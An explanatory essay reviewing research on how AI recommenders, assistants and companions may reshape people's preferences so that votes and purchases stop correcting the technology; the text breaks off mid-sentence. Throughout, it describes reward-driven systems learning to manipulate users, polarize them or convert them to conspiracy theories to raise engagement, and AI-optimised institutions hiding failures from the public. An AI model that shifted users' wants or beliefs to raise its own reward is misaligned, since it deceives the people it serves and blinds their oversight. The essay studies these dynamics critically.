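# When AI shapes what people want: can votes and purchases still correct it?

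## How could AI break democratic and market feedback by changing what people want?

Preference shaping is any lasting effect that a system has on what its users want, whether or not anyone intended it. Schools, advertisers and churches have always shaped preferences. The worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that it could change the preferences societies rely on to keep technology in check. Voters can turn against a harmful product and customers can stop buying it, but if the product also changes what they want, they may approve outcomes they would otherwise have rejected.

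Most of the concern is about three kinds of system. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what a user sees, such as posts, videos or products. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes commercial recommenders as inferring what users like from their past behaviour and aiming to prompt more behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or a longer visit. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The line between assistants and companions depends on the user. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that a growing number of people describe general-purpose models as close friends.

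### Votes and purchases as feedback

Feedback here means the process by which votes, purchases and complaints push institutions and firms to change course. For politics there is a well-tested model of it. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. When policy is "colder" than people would like, they call for more; policymakers supply more; and the call fades as the gap closes. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, write the public's signal as

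$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

where $P_t$ is the level of policy at time $t$, $P^*_t$ is the level the public prefers, and $R_t$ is how much more or less policy people ask for. A companion equation describes how policy then changes:

$$\Delta P_t = \rho + \gamma_1 R_{t-1} + \gamma_2 G_{t-1} + \mu_t$$

Here $G$ stands for which parties govern, $\rho$ is a constant, and $\mu$ is an error term. The coefficient $\gamma_1$ measures how closely policy follows opinion between elections, and $\gamma_2$ measures how much elections affect policy by changing who governs.

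Soroka and Wlezien compared budgets with opinion polls in the United States, Britain and Canada across 19 policy domains. They found that people asked for less spending once it had risen, and that spending followed what people asked for. A later panel of 17 countries also supported this model, though political institutions strengthened or weakened the link. The feedback works in domains that voters care about, but the public may not respond to policy at all in obscure ones. These findings may not apply to rules for chatbots, which could easily be an obscure domain, and the studies measured spending rather than regulation.

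Consumers influence markets through what they buy, since firms make more of what sells and drop what doesn't. People can use this influence deliberately by boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues class voting and consumer choice together as the explicit ways people steer large systems. They add that people have also had implicit influence, because economies and states have so far needed human labour and cooperation to run.

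### Preference, belief, attitude and behaviour

Much of the research on AI's influence measures something other than preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one option above another.

| | What it is | Example: a parent and AI companions | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A view of what the world is like | Thinks companions make lonely teenagers lonelier | Agreement with a factual statement |
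| Attitude | Liking or disliking one thing | Dislikes companion apps | A rating on a scale |
| Preference | Ranking one thing above another | Would rather have strict rules than easy access | A ranking or trade-off between options |
| Behaviour | What a person does on one occasion | Cancels a subscription | Clicks, purchases, votes |

A change of belief can change how someone votes without changing what they want. If good evidence or a lie convinces the parent in the table that companions are harmless, she may stop voting for strict rules while still wanting the same things for her child.

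Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what people want. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences and behaviour cause each other, since people do what they like and also come to like what they have been doing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems shape human preferences, citing a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users. The experiment altered people's feeds and found a shift in the emotion they expressed, which is a change in behaviour. Their preferences may or may not have changed too.

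In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition, a purchase always reflects what the buyer prefers, and it makes no sense to ask whether a compulsive user really wants the product. Economists have largely not followed him. Preferences also differ from interests. Soroka and Wlezien give the example of wealthy people who support redistribution. Elections transmit people's preferences, whatever their interests are.

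### Lost force and altered wishes

Feedback can break when people's wishes stay the same but stop affecting outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe countries where citizens are formally sovereign and still vote for what they prefer, but high-level decisions no longer depend on the result. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as oil-rich states already do, and households without wages have little money to signal their preferences to firms. In the equations above, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ fall toward zero.

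The argument about preference shaping concerns a different breakdown. Votes and purchases still influence governments and firms as strongly as before, but they express wishes that AI has altered. This changes $P^*$ and leaves the coefficients the same.

Suppose the public wants 8 units of regulation and has 3, so the signal is +5. Lawmakers can reduce the signal to zero by raising regulation to 8. It also falls to zero if years of using the product lower the public's preferred level to 3, even though no law has changed. An observer who tracks only complaints can't tell which happened. Checking the law as well would show that the preferred level had fallen, but not why. The preferred level itself mostly goes unmeasured because, as Wlezien and Soroka explain, pollsters rarely ask people how much policy they want and instead ask whether the government is doing too little.

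Stronger democratic institutions are the obvious remedy when votes lose their force, but they do nothing about changes in what people want. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. Sahoo (2026) adds in *Memetic Capture* that people notice when their votes stop counting, whereas an altered preference looks like "a change in what humans want". On this account, boycotts and elections fail to correct altered preferences because they depend on people recognising that they have lost something.

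### An example with 100 voters

Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal to leave AI companions for teenagers unregulated, and it fails 60 to 40. Over the next few years, many of these voters use companions themselves, and 15 of the opponents change their minds, though 11 would have been enough to reverse the result. At the second vote, the proposal passes 55 to 45. Officials count every ballot correctly, and the legislature does what the majority asked.

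The count doesn't show why the 15 changed sides, because they all cast the same ballot whatever their reason. Some may have learned from experience that the early fears were exaggerated, which is how people ought to learn about a new product. Others may have grown fond of an AI companion and now care more about easy access than about the protection they used to want for teenagers.

To measure the technology's influence, the second vote has to be compared with a no-AI baseline, meaning how the same people's preferences would have developed without the technology. Comparing it with the first vote isn't enough, because opinion changes over time anyway. If support would have risen from 40 to 48 without the technology, then the technology accounts for 7 of the 15 converts, and those 7 decided the vote. If support would have risen to 52, the technology only added 3 votes to a majority that would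 have existed anyway. The second vote combines what economists call *exogenous* preferences, which form outside the system being judged, with *endogenous* preferences, which that system helps to form.

Sahoo calls this sort of drift self-concealing, but in the example it is hidden from at most the 15 opponents who changed their minds. The other 45 can see their former allies leaving and can object, so the drift would go completely unnoticed only if nearly everyone changed their minds.

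AI can distort market feedback without changing what a majority wants. Suppose a woman subscribes to an AI companion out of curiosity and, a year later, renews her monthly subscription for the twelfth time. The company takes the renewal as a sign of satisfaction, as would any economist who infers preferences from choices. When she signed up, she preferred an evening with friends to an evening with the chatbot; now she prefers the chatbot. Her renewal accurately reflects her current preference, but it cannot show whether the product met an existing want or created a new one. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises this as a problem for welfare economics, which often judges how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer. According to the paper, satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent to the flourishing that goes with a commitment a person has reflected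 on, endorses and could still revise.

Recommender systems are built around the company's interpretation of what people want. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has widely abandoned systems that use people's own ratings, because those systems predict behaviour less well.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Institutions correct technology by responding to what people want.
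2. AI changes what people want.
3. The change favours the technology or those who deploy it.
4. People would not have endorsed the change.
5. Nothing else corrects the error.

If all five hold, voters and customers can approve a harmful outcome through elections and markets that are working as designed.

The thermostat studies support the claim that institutions respond to what people want, at least for public spending on issues voters care about. Where institutions never responded, AI has no feedback to break, so this argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks democratic institutions don't respond to voters.

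Whether AI changes what people want is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between recommenders, assistants and companions. The direction of any change matters as much as its size. If AI changed people's wants at random, the effects would roughly cancel out, so the argument that it could break democratic and market feedback depends on a shift in favor of the technology or its owners. *Polarization by Design* (2025) suggests why elites might try to cause such a shift. They need public support for policy, and once AI makes persuasion cheap, they have reason to treat the distribution of public preferences as something they can choose. In the paper's model, however, an elite that shapes opinion pushes society toward polarization, which is quite different from winning the public over. A shift may also happen without a motive. A firm that trains a companion to lengthen conversations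 could make users fonder of it without planning to.

The premise about endorsement distinguishes harmful changes in what people want from those that education brings about. It concerns what Franklin and colleagues call *preference-change preferences*, or preferences about how one's own preferences form. Survey evidence on them is thin. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the trait respondents most disliked was AI advancing a position and trying to influence users, and many wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". But only 18% opposed the trait, and open advocacy differs from slow change through daily use. Polls also can't settle the philosophical question of what test a changed preference should pass.

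The last of the five claims, that nothing else corrects the error, looks the most open to challenge. Courts, doctors, journalists and the 45 unconverted voters may all object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related complaint that scenarios of gradual harm from AI, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that reinforces the harm but none that hinders it, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička's counterexamples range from the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–1812, to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. In most of these cases people were defending their livelihoods, and people who lose their livelihoods know it. They are less likely to resist when AI damages the wants that would have led them to do so. Jedlička partly allows for this, expecting some people to become more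 accepting of AI systems as they grow attached to them, and others to react against them.

### Why slow harm is awkward for those who trust institutions

Jedlička's underlying objection is that such scenarios are deterministic. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In the strong form, technology determines social change. In the weaker form, each influences the other, but technical momentum still has the larger effect. The rival view, the social shaping of technology, is that social groups, institutions and choices determine what a technology becomes. *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (2025) applies this view to chatbots, drawing on 1984 work by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. On this view, different social groups attach different meanings to an artefact, and those meanings shape its development.

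The same paper observes that artefacts also change society. This makes preference shaping a problem for the social view, because technology may have changed the groups that shape it. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) urges researchers who build search and other information systems to reject determinism and deliberately choose the futures they desire. That advice is sensible as long as the technology has not already shaped those desires.

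Slow change gives institutions time to adapt to AI, which helps against a sudden shock but may not help against a drift in preferences, because people are exposed to AI throughout that time. The 15 voters changed their minds over years of use. People who trust institutions to adapt usually find it reassuring that change is slow. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, for example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades, which gives law and custom time to adjust. The example of the 15 voters also has every usual sign of institutional health, including an honest count and a responsive legislature, so a defender of institutions cannot answer the argument by pointing to those signs.

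## Who has made this argument, and what does each version claim?

The argument about preference shaping combines ideas mostly from five writers or groups, who disagree about what would change people's wants. It could be an AI that sincerely tries to help, a company's training target, a propagandist, or undirected competition among products and ideas. The cause matters for prevention, since a ban on propaganda wouldn't stop a helpful assistant from changing what people want.

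### Helpful systems and deliberate manipulators

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that even an "aligned" AI, one that tries to do what its users or operators want, could corrupt its users' values. Dai started from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier works well on pictures like the ones in its training data but can make absurd mistakes on unusual ones, and attackers can search for pictures that fool it, called adversarial examples. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of this weakness. People form their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range their reactions may be close to random.

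An aligned AI could take people outside that range by doing what they asked. It might give them power or new options faster than their moral thinking could adjust, including pleasures more addictive than any video game. If a user asked it to find what she would like most, it would search a huge space of possibilities, and some of the top results might be adversarial examples for her values. If she asked for help with a moral question, it might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai granted that new technologies bring new addictions with or without AI, but was concerned that AI would speed up the technologies more than people's understanding of how to handle them.

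An obvious objection is that a person's values can't be mistaken if they are the standard for judging everything else. Dai replied that it seems wrong to treat near-random reactions to strange situations as what someone really wants, but admitted to having no formal account of this. Without one, it's hard to tell corrupted wants from discoveries. For example, someone who tries an unfamiliar cuisine and loves it is also reacting to something outside the range of experience that formed her tastes.

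Another objection is that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but thought that both can err in the same direction, as they seem to when a cult recruits someone.

Dai also worried about people who deliberately try to change others' values. They have an advantage because it is easy to measure whether a target has accepted the new values, and therefore easy to train an AI to produce that result. A defensive AI would have to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People could protect themselves by cutting off outside contact, but that would also end their moral development. This tradeoff favors people who are already certain of their values, since they lose little by blocking every message that might change their minds.

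Deliberate manipulation is also central to the scenario, set in 2040, in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI could wear down a society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. One of these harms is manipulation, in which people use AI to produce personalized propaganda that plays on group identities and prejudices. Each success leaves the target more vulnerable to the next attempt. Unlike a poster or a television advertisement, AI assistants built into recommender systems can keep up the pressure and adapt it to each person's responses.

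In Kasirzadeh's story, the shock is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. People riot, and the distrust that propagandists have spread makes it harder to restore order. Manipulation has mostly damaged people's beliefs and their trust in each other, which leaves them less able to cooperate. This would be a serious harm, but a different one from an election in which satisfied voters approve something they would once have rejected.

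### Training objectives

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019), a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the best-known version of the claim that preference shaping needs no manipulator. His example is an algorithm that selects posts for a social media feed and is trained to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. The algorithm can raise that probability by learning what the user likes, or by changing the user's preferences "so that they become more predictable", because it is easier to choose clickable posts for a predictable person. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the algorithm would do better by making users more extreme. This could happen without the company wanting it or the algorithm understanding politics.

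Later in the book, Russell explains more generally that a machine might set out to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Later researchers have modelled mathematically when training creates such an incentive. Russell doesn't propose a ban on all machine influence over preferences, which he thinks would be impossible because any useful household robot would change what its owner wanted.

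Russell went far beyond this mechanism when he listed its consequences, which included the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. He still stated without qualification that the algorithms learn to manipulate people.

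A question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, challenged that part too. Its author accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did, because making a person more predictable is hard and the gain would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The author also noted that an algorithm can introduce someone to a new YouTube channel, and so change what they click on, without changing their preferences. One reply cited an experiment in which Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. This method counts later rewards as well as the next click, so in theory it could reward the system for changing users. The experiment shows that a company had tried a suitable method, but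 not that the method changed anyone's preferences.

Russell's claim also differs from the argument about feedback. That argument requires people's wants to shift in favor of the technology or its owners, whereas Russell's mechanism makes people predictable. A committed extremist may click predictably and also vote to break up the platform. So the mechanism fits markets, where the clicks themselves bring in revenue, better than it fits elections. Russell doesn't expect much of elections anyway. He estimates that they give governments about one byte of information every few years, while companies go to greater lengths to learn what their customers prefer.

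In *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) extended the worry about training targets from social media to society as a whole. His example is a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure over short periods. As it improves, institutions' ability to persuade Bob will grow much faster than their ability to help him.

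In Christiano's story, companies pursue profit and end up manipulating consumers. Police forces pursue low complaint numbers and a public that feels safe, and end up hiding their failures. At first, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to fix without relying on more machine learning, which again optimizes for whatever is easy to measure. Some countries may try to slow down, but they fall behind the others economically and militarily. Most people may never agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer for a while.

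Most of the harm in this story comes from false beliefs. Christiano's citizens still want safe streets and wrongly think they have them. Bob may want the same society as before and vote for Alice because an AI has misled him about what she would do. His vote then poorly reflects what he wants, so democratic feedback breaks even though nothing has shaped his preferences. Misled people are also easier to help than people whose wants have changed, because they would object if they learned the truth, whereas people with changed wants might learn all the facts and still not object.

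A commenter suggested that Christiano's post left out "memetic warfare", in which people use AI to spread ideas that drive everyone mad. Christiano called this a separate problem. His post was about what happens if nobody learns to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend, and Dai's worries would remain even if someone learned to build it.

### Competition among products and ideas

Kulveit and colleagues wrote the paper that people now cite most often for this worry, but it mainly argues that votes and purchases lose their force once institutions stop needing people. None of its six core claims is that AI will change what people want. For now, institutions still need people a great deal. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Armies and police forces consist of people who can refuse orders.

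That idea appears mostly in the section on culture, where Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas, practices and values as competing to spread, much as organisms do. Until now ideas have needed people to hold them and pass them on, which has limited the harm they could do. Useful ones, such as recipes and currency, spread because the communities that adopted them did well, while very harmful ones tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. If AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on, an idea could spread without being good for people, or even appealing to them.

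Competition can steer people's wants even if nobody plans it. Suppose ten companies release AI companions, and one companion happens to make its users care less about seeing friends. Those users stay subscribed for longer, so its maker earns more, and the other companies copy the design without knowing why it works. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make this kind of trial and error much faster. Companies already test different versions of a product on different users and keep whichever gets the best response, and AI could try far more versions than a human team could. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some deliberate influence. They cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as a historical example of companies using money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

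Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an example of an idea that spreads through machines. Sydney was an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. The example shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily, but it doesn't show that anyone's wants changed.

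### The two footnotes

The part of the paper about culture has a problem that the rest of it mostly avoids. In their first footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system "satisfies what humans want". They apply this to governments and economies as well as to AI systems. They give no formula, but for regulation the definition could be written in the notation of the thermostat model:

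$$A_t = -\,|P^*_t - P_t|$$

Here $A_t$ is the alignment score, and the best possible score is zero. When the public wants 8 units of regulation and has 3, as in the earlier example, the score is −5. It rises to zero if legislators pass 5 more units or if a company gets the public to want only 3. By this definition, a system that changes people's wants to match what it already provides is as well aligned as one that gives people what they originally wanted.

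The obvious repair is to specify whose wants count, or from when. One option is to use the wants people had before the change, but then every change of mind counts as a loss. A country that banned child labor after opinion turned against it would score badly by its old preferences. Another option is the no-AI baseline, meaning the wants people would have had without AI. But a reply to Dai's question *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* observes that this baseline gets harder to work out as AI becomes more involved in people's lives. Researchers can compare users with non-users only while some non-users remain. The reply adds that ethical systems disagree about which changes are corruption and which are improvement, so even a perfect estimate of the baseline wouldn't settle which set of wants was better.

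Kulveit and colleagues recognize part of this problem in their fourth footnote, where they grant that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Their example is the modern Western ideal of individual freedom, which many past cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. They respond that it is still possible to study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare.

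This is a sensible reply, but it changes the measure from satisfied wants to welfare. An AI companion that leaves its users isolated and content could score perfectly on the first and poorly on the second. Justifying the low score requires an account of welfare that doesn't reduce to people getting what they want, and the footnote doesn't give one. Economists who measure welfare by satisfied preferences would still face the original problem. Kulveit and colleagues also return to the original standard in their conclusion, where they hope that human values and preferences will keep guiding society.

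Their main argument is much less vulnerable, because people who can't afford food, or whose votes no longer affect policy, have lost something by almost any measure. The problem arises with people who still have their money and their votes, and who get what they have come to want.

### How the versions compare

| Version | What steers the change | Pace | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai | Users' own requests, or people who use AI to change others | Faster than moral thinking can adjust | Values |
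| Russell | A target such as click-through | Already under way in 2019 | Preferences, which become more predictable |
| Christiano | Targets that are easy to measure | Gradual | Beliefs |
| Kasirzadeh | Mostly people who misuse AI | Slow build-up, then sudden collapse | Beliefs and trust |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition among firms, states and ideas | Gradual, though culture may speed up | People's influence, and to some extent their wants |

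None of these versions requires an AI with goals of its own. Russell's algorithm has only the target that a company gave it. Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves in a separate part of the post, but his story about measurable targets doesn't depend on them. So developers can't answer the argument by showing that their models have no hidden goals. A model could pass every test for hidden goals and still beat competing products because its users come to want more of it.

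The versions differ more on pace. Dai's worry is strongest if technology moves too fast for people to adjust, so slowing down would help. A company that trains on clicks could keep changing its users even if technology moved slowly. Kulveit and colleagues think much depends on whether society has time to develop cultural "antibodies", their term for a shared understanding of a new risk and how to deal with it.

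### Later versions and a critic

Two papers from 2026 give preference change a bigger role than Kulveit and colleagues did. One of them, by Sahoo, treats culture as the critical system because culture forms the preferences people use to judge a cultural loss, so they may never notice the loss. But people can sometimes notice cultural change. Kulveit and colleagues say that society has slowly and painfully become aware of social media addiction and online radicalization, even though social media was shaping culture the whole time. Sahoo could reply that AI will work faster than social media did, and Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to have less time to build up resistance. But that prediction about speed is a weaker claim than saying people can't see such changes at all.

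The other paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), is about whether relying on an AI assistant leads individual users to distorted perceptions of reality or to value judgments that aren't authentically their own. It connects this to gradual disempowerment through competition at work. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, but their work expresses different values from the work of people without AI, then the economy and culture will increasingly reflect the teams' values, even if nobody outside the teams has changed their mind. Human-only teams also provide a small-scale no-AI baseline, which researchers could measure for as long as such teams exist.

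Jedlička criticizes both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out opposition. Both borrow the idea of society as a set of interacting systems but omit the sociology of conflict, which studies how groups organize and fight over what happens to them. They also assume that people won't reflect on what is happening. Jedlička finds this implausible, because people respond to a technology according to how they interpret it, and those interpretations can change quickly.

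The charge is too strong as it stands. Kasirzadeh's model includes partial recoveries, and citizens in her account resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues write that people can deliberately guide culture through education and criticism. They also ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies with an incentive to replace workers will also spend money on changing policy and public opinion. That is a reason to expect opposition to be difficult, but Jedlička is right that neither paper shows it would fail.

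Jedlička also complains that such scenarios project current trends forward but assume that attitudes will stay the same. That may be a fair criticism of the argument about jobs and taxes, but not of the argument about preferences, which predicts that attitudes will change. People increasingly use AI systems to learn about AI. If their response to AI depends on how they interpret it, a system that shapes their interpretations can also shape their response.

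## Why would a system trained to satisfy people learn to change them?

Russell pointed out that a recommender trained to get clicks can get more of them by changing what its users like. A training objective contains an influence incentive when the strategy that scores best includes changing the user. Other researchers have since used mathematics and simulations to work out when such incentives arise.

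### Reward and planning horizon

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. In a recommender, the action might be showing a video, and the reward might be a click or a minute of viewing. For a chatbot, the reward might be a thumbs-up.

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which the software adds up reward. A system with a horizon of one, which researchers call myopic, counts only the response to the current video. With a horizon of 100, a dull video can be worth showing if it leads to more viewing over the next 99 steps.

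Suppose some pattern of recommendations happens to make users more interested in celebrity gossip, which the site has plenty of. They click more in the following weeks, and training strengthens the pattern that came before the clicks. This can happen without the software representing users' tastes as something it could change.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most training methods assume that the standard for a good outcome stays fixed, as it does in chess. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. Their model contains:

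- states $s$, which describe the situation outside the person;
- actions $a$, which the system can take;
- the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods;
- a reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, which is the score a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives when action $a$ turns situation $s$ into $s'$;
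- a transition rule, which gives the probability that an action will lead to each new situation and cognitive state.

A recommender collects clicks as it goes along, so each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, its total reward is

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The problem is that the person scores each action by their preferences at time $t$, marked by the subscript $\theta_t$, and the system's earlier actions helped to shape those preferences.

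To define influence, Carroll and colleagues use a no-AI baseline. They imagine a policy, $\pi_{noop}$, that always does nothing, and ask how the person's cognitive state would develop under it. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes the probabilities of those developments:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{noop})$$

An influence incentive exists if every policy that maximizes the objective influences the person in this sense. The definition is meant to include accidental side effects. It is also broader than preference shaping, since it covers systems that change only someone's beliefs.

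The paper's main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his old self. The original Bob scores being shown the theories at −100. Once converted, he scores each later showing at +100. The original Bob scores doing nothing at 10 points a step, if we use the figure from another example that the paper describes as mathematically identical.

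| Steps counted | Total from doing nothing | Reward for the latest push | Total from pushing every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | +100 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | +100 | 200 |

After $H$ steps, pushing has earned $100H - 200$ points and doing nothing has earned $10H$, so pushing is ahead from the third step on. A system that plans only one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, while one that plans three or more converts him. The company's records would then show one complaint followed by lasting satisfaction.

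Replacing −100 with a larger penalty, in case Bob really hates the idea, would only delay the result. If the first push carried a penalty of 10,000 points, pushing would still give a higher total score from step 113. Bob could block it at every horizon only if his objection grew with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could inflate his scores in the same way, so the two Bobs would keep raising their scores to outweigh each other forever.

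The same numbers can also describe a change many people would welcome. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge at the time but is glad of it once she has energy. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so an incentive to influence someone doesn't show that the influence is bad. The paper compares eight objectives a designer might use when preferences can change, and finds a flaw in each.

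### Why patience makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the result for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible cognitive states, every action has a certain outcome, and the change is permanent. (Bob falls just outside this class, because he reverts when the pushing stops.) Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step over an endless run. The theorem states that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

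$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then maximizing $U_{RT}$ creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon. The first term is the average reward from the changed person, $\theta_\Delta$, starting from the situation just after the change. The second is the best average that any policy in $\Pi_0$, the set of policies that never change the person, can get from the original person, $\theta_0$.

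If changing a person would earn a system even slightly more points per step in the long run, the system scores highest by changing them, provided it gives enough weight to future steps. If the change loses the system $C$ points once and then earns it $g$ extra points at every later step, the system recovers the loss after roughly $C/g$ steps.

The theorem describes the best possible policy, which real training may never find. Designers also often give distant rewards less weight, and then a late gain may not make up for an early loss. The biggest assumption is that the person can become someone who yields more reward. The theorem doesn't show how many people this is true of, or for which products, because that depends on psychology.

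The theorem does help support one premise of the feedback argument, that AI shifts people's wants in favor of the technology or its owners. Reward is whatever the company measures, so a change in people's wants that raises it is good for the company by that measure. Like Russell's mechanism, this gives a reason to expect such a shift in markets, though not necessarily in elections.

### Why short horizons don't solve the problem

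Keeping systems myopic is an obvious precaution, since converting Bob increases reward only in the long run, but it isn't enough to stop them from changing people. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a myopic system would favor a misleading clickbait headline because it gets more engagement than ordinary news at first, even though it leaves the reader disillusioned with the site's recommendations.

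Suppose a trusting reader gives 3 points to clickbait and 2 to ordinary news. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader gives 1 point to anything. A system with a horizon of one step picks clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points and showing only news earns 6, so a system with a longer horizon would start with news. The myopic system changes the reader for the worse because it ignores the points it loses later.

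YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn strategies that a myopic one could not, such as showing a sequence of videos that builds a compulsive habit. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users. A designer who shortens the horizon to prevent such habits may bring back clickbait.

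### Simulated readers and voters

In the earliest of the simulation studies, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike asked when software will discover such an incentive. A distributional shift is a change in the data a system encounters, and it is auto-induced if the system's own behavior causes it. Krueger and colleagues noticed that the incentive can stay hidden when training credits only immediate results, because the software then never learns that changing users would raise its score.

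One experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary programs of this kind almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Each program still learned only from the current round, but in large populations the programs often came to cooperate. A program that had cooperated in the last round began the next one with an extra point, so it was more likely to survive and be copied.

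Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site where showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, and it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers had programmed the readers to change, so the finding was that selection among recommenders increased the change. This happened only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Moving programs between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well on the news site.

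Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that does plan ahead. It showed each simulated user 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles, which simplifies an effect reported in studies of social media.

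With left-wing users, the recommender began by testing their tastes. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half of the session these users had become more partisan, and it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarize the centrist, so it mostly stuck to what that user already liked. Showing unpopular articles lost clicks early in the session but gained more later, just as the first push with Bob lost 100 points at first.

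Polarizing users gained the system little, though. A crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then used whichever had done best, got similar total engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on polarizing users even though other strategies worked about as well. The result also suggests that a company might lose little engagement by ruling out polarizing strategies, at least if real users resemble the simulated ones.

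Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to do that. They trained a model on records of past behavior to forecast how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deployed it. For comparison, they forecast the same users' preferences under a recommender that chose items at random, which they treated as an approximation to having no recommender. Their measure of the gap is

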